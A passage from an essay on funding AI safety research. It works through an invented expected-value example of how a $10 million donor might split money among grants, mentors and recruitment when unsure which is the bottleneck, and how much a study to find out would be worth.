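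Independent donors can partly correct for this by funding what Anthropic's staff can't or won't. METR, for example, will still need other donors however rich Anthropic's employees become. Coefficient Giving estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety itself, because they include work it is badly placed to fund. It has an interest in attracting those donors, but it is also admitting that its own spending hasn't covered everything worthwhile.

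### Choosing without knowing the constraint

Suppose a donor has $10 million and thinks there is a 30% chance that money is the constraint, a 50% chance that mentors are and a 20% chance that people are. Recruitment can't absorb the whole sum, so the donor compares three portfolios by how many researcher-years each would add. The researcher-year figures are invented.

| Portfolio | Money scarce (30%) | Mentors scarce (50%) | People scarce (20%) | Expected output |
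|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on grants | 100 | 20 | 10 | 42 |
| All on mentors | 30 | 100 | 20 | 63 |
| A third each on grants, mentors and recruitment | 60 | 60 | 50 | 58 |

The mentor portfolio has the highest expected output of the three, at 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 63 researcher-years. The even split produces five fewer on average, but it always produces at least 50, while the mentor portfolio could produce only 20.

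The ranking also depends on the donor's guess about how likely a mentor shortage is. If the other two probabilities stay in a ratio of three to two, funding mentors is best only when that guess is above 43%. The even split is best between 17% and 43%, and grants are best below 17%. A donor who guessed 50% but could easily have guessed 40% has good reason to choose the split.

Now suppose a study could reveal the true constraint before the donor spends anything. The donor would choose grants if money were scarce, mentors if mentors were and the split if people were. The expected output would be 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. If the study costs *x* million dollars and output is proportional to what remains, the donor breaks even when

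90 × (10 − x) / 10 = 63

which gives x = 3. The most the donor should pay is $3 million, nearly a third of the budget.

No real study would be that reliable. If it pointed to the true constraint 80% of the time and to each of the other two 10% of the time, expected output would be 79.3 and the study's maximum value would fall to about $2.1 million. That is still far more than some useful evidence would cost. For a study of 272 people, the 816 hours of blind expert ratings would cost about $555,000 at $680 an hour.

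Delaying the whole gift to wait for the 80% study wouldn't be worthwhile if the delay made research more than 21% less valuable, even if the study were free. A donor who expects AI to change quickly might reasonably refuse to wait years for a lottery's full results, but could hold back part of the money until someone has analysed old application records. Alternatively, the donor could fund the even split now and use the study to guide next year's gifts.

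If one donor paid for a study, all the others could use its results. Ten donors with $10 million each could together justify paying about $21 million for the 80% study, but each would prefer that another paid. A funder that makes $1 billion of AI grants a year has much less reason to wait for someone else to pay, because the study would pay for itself if it improved those grants by even 1%.
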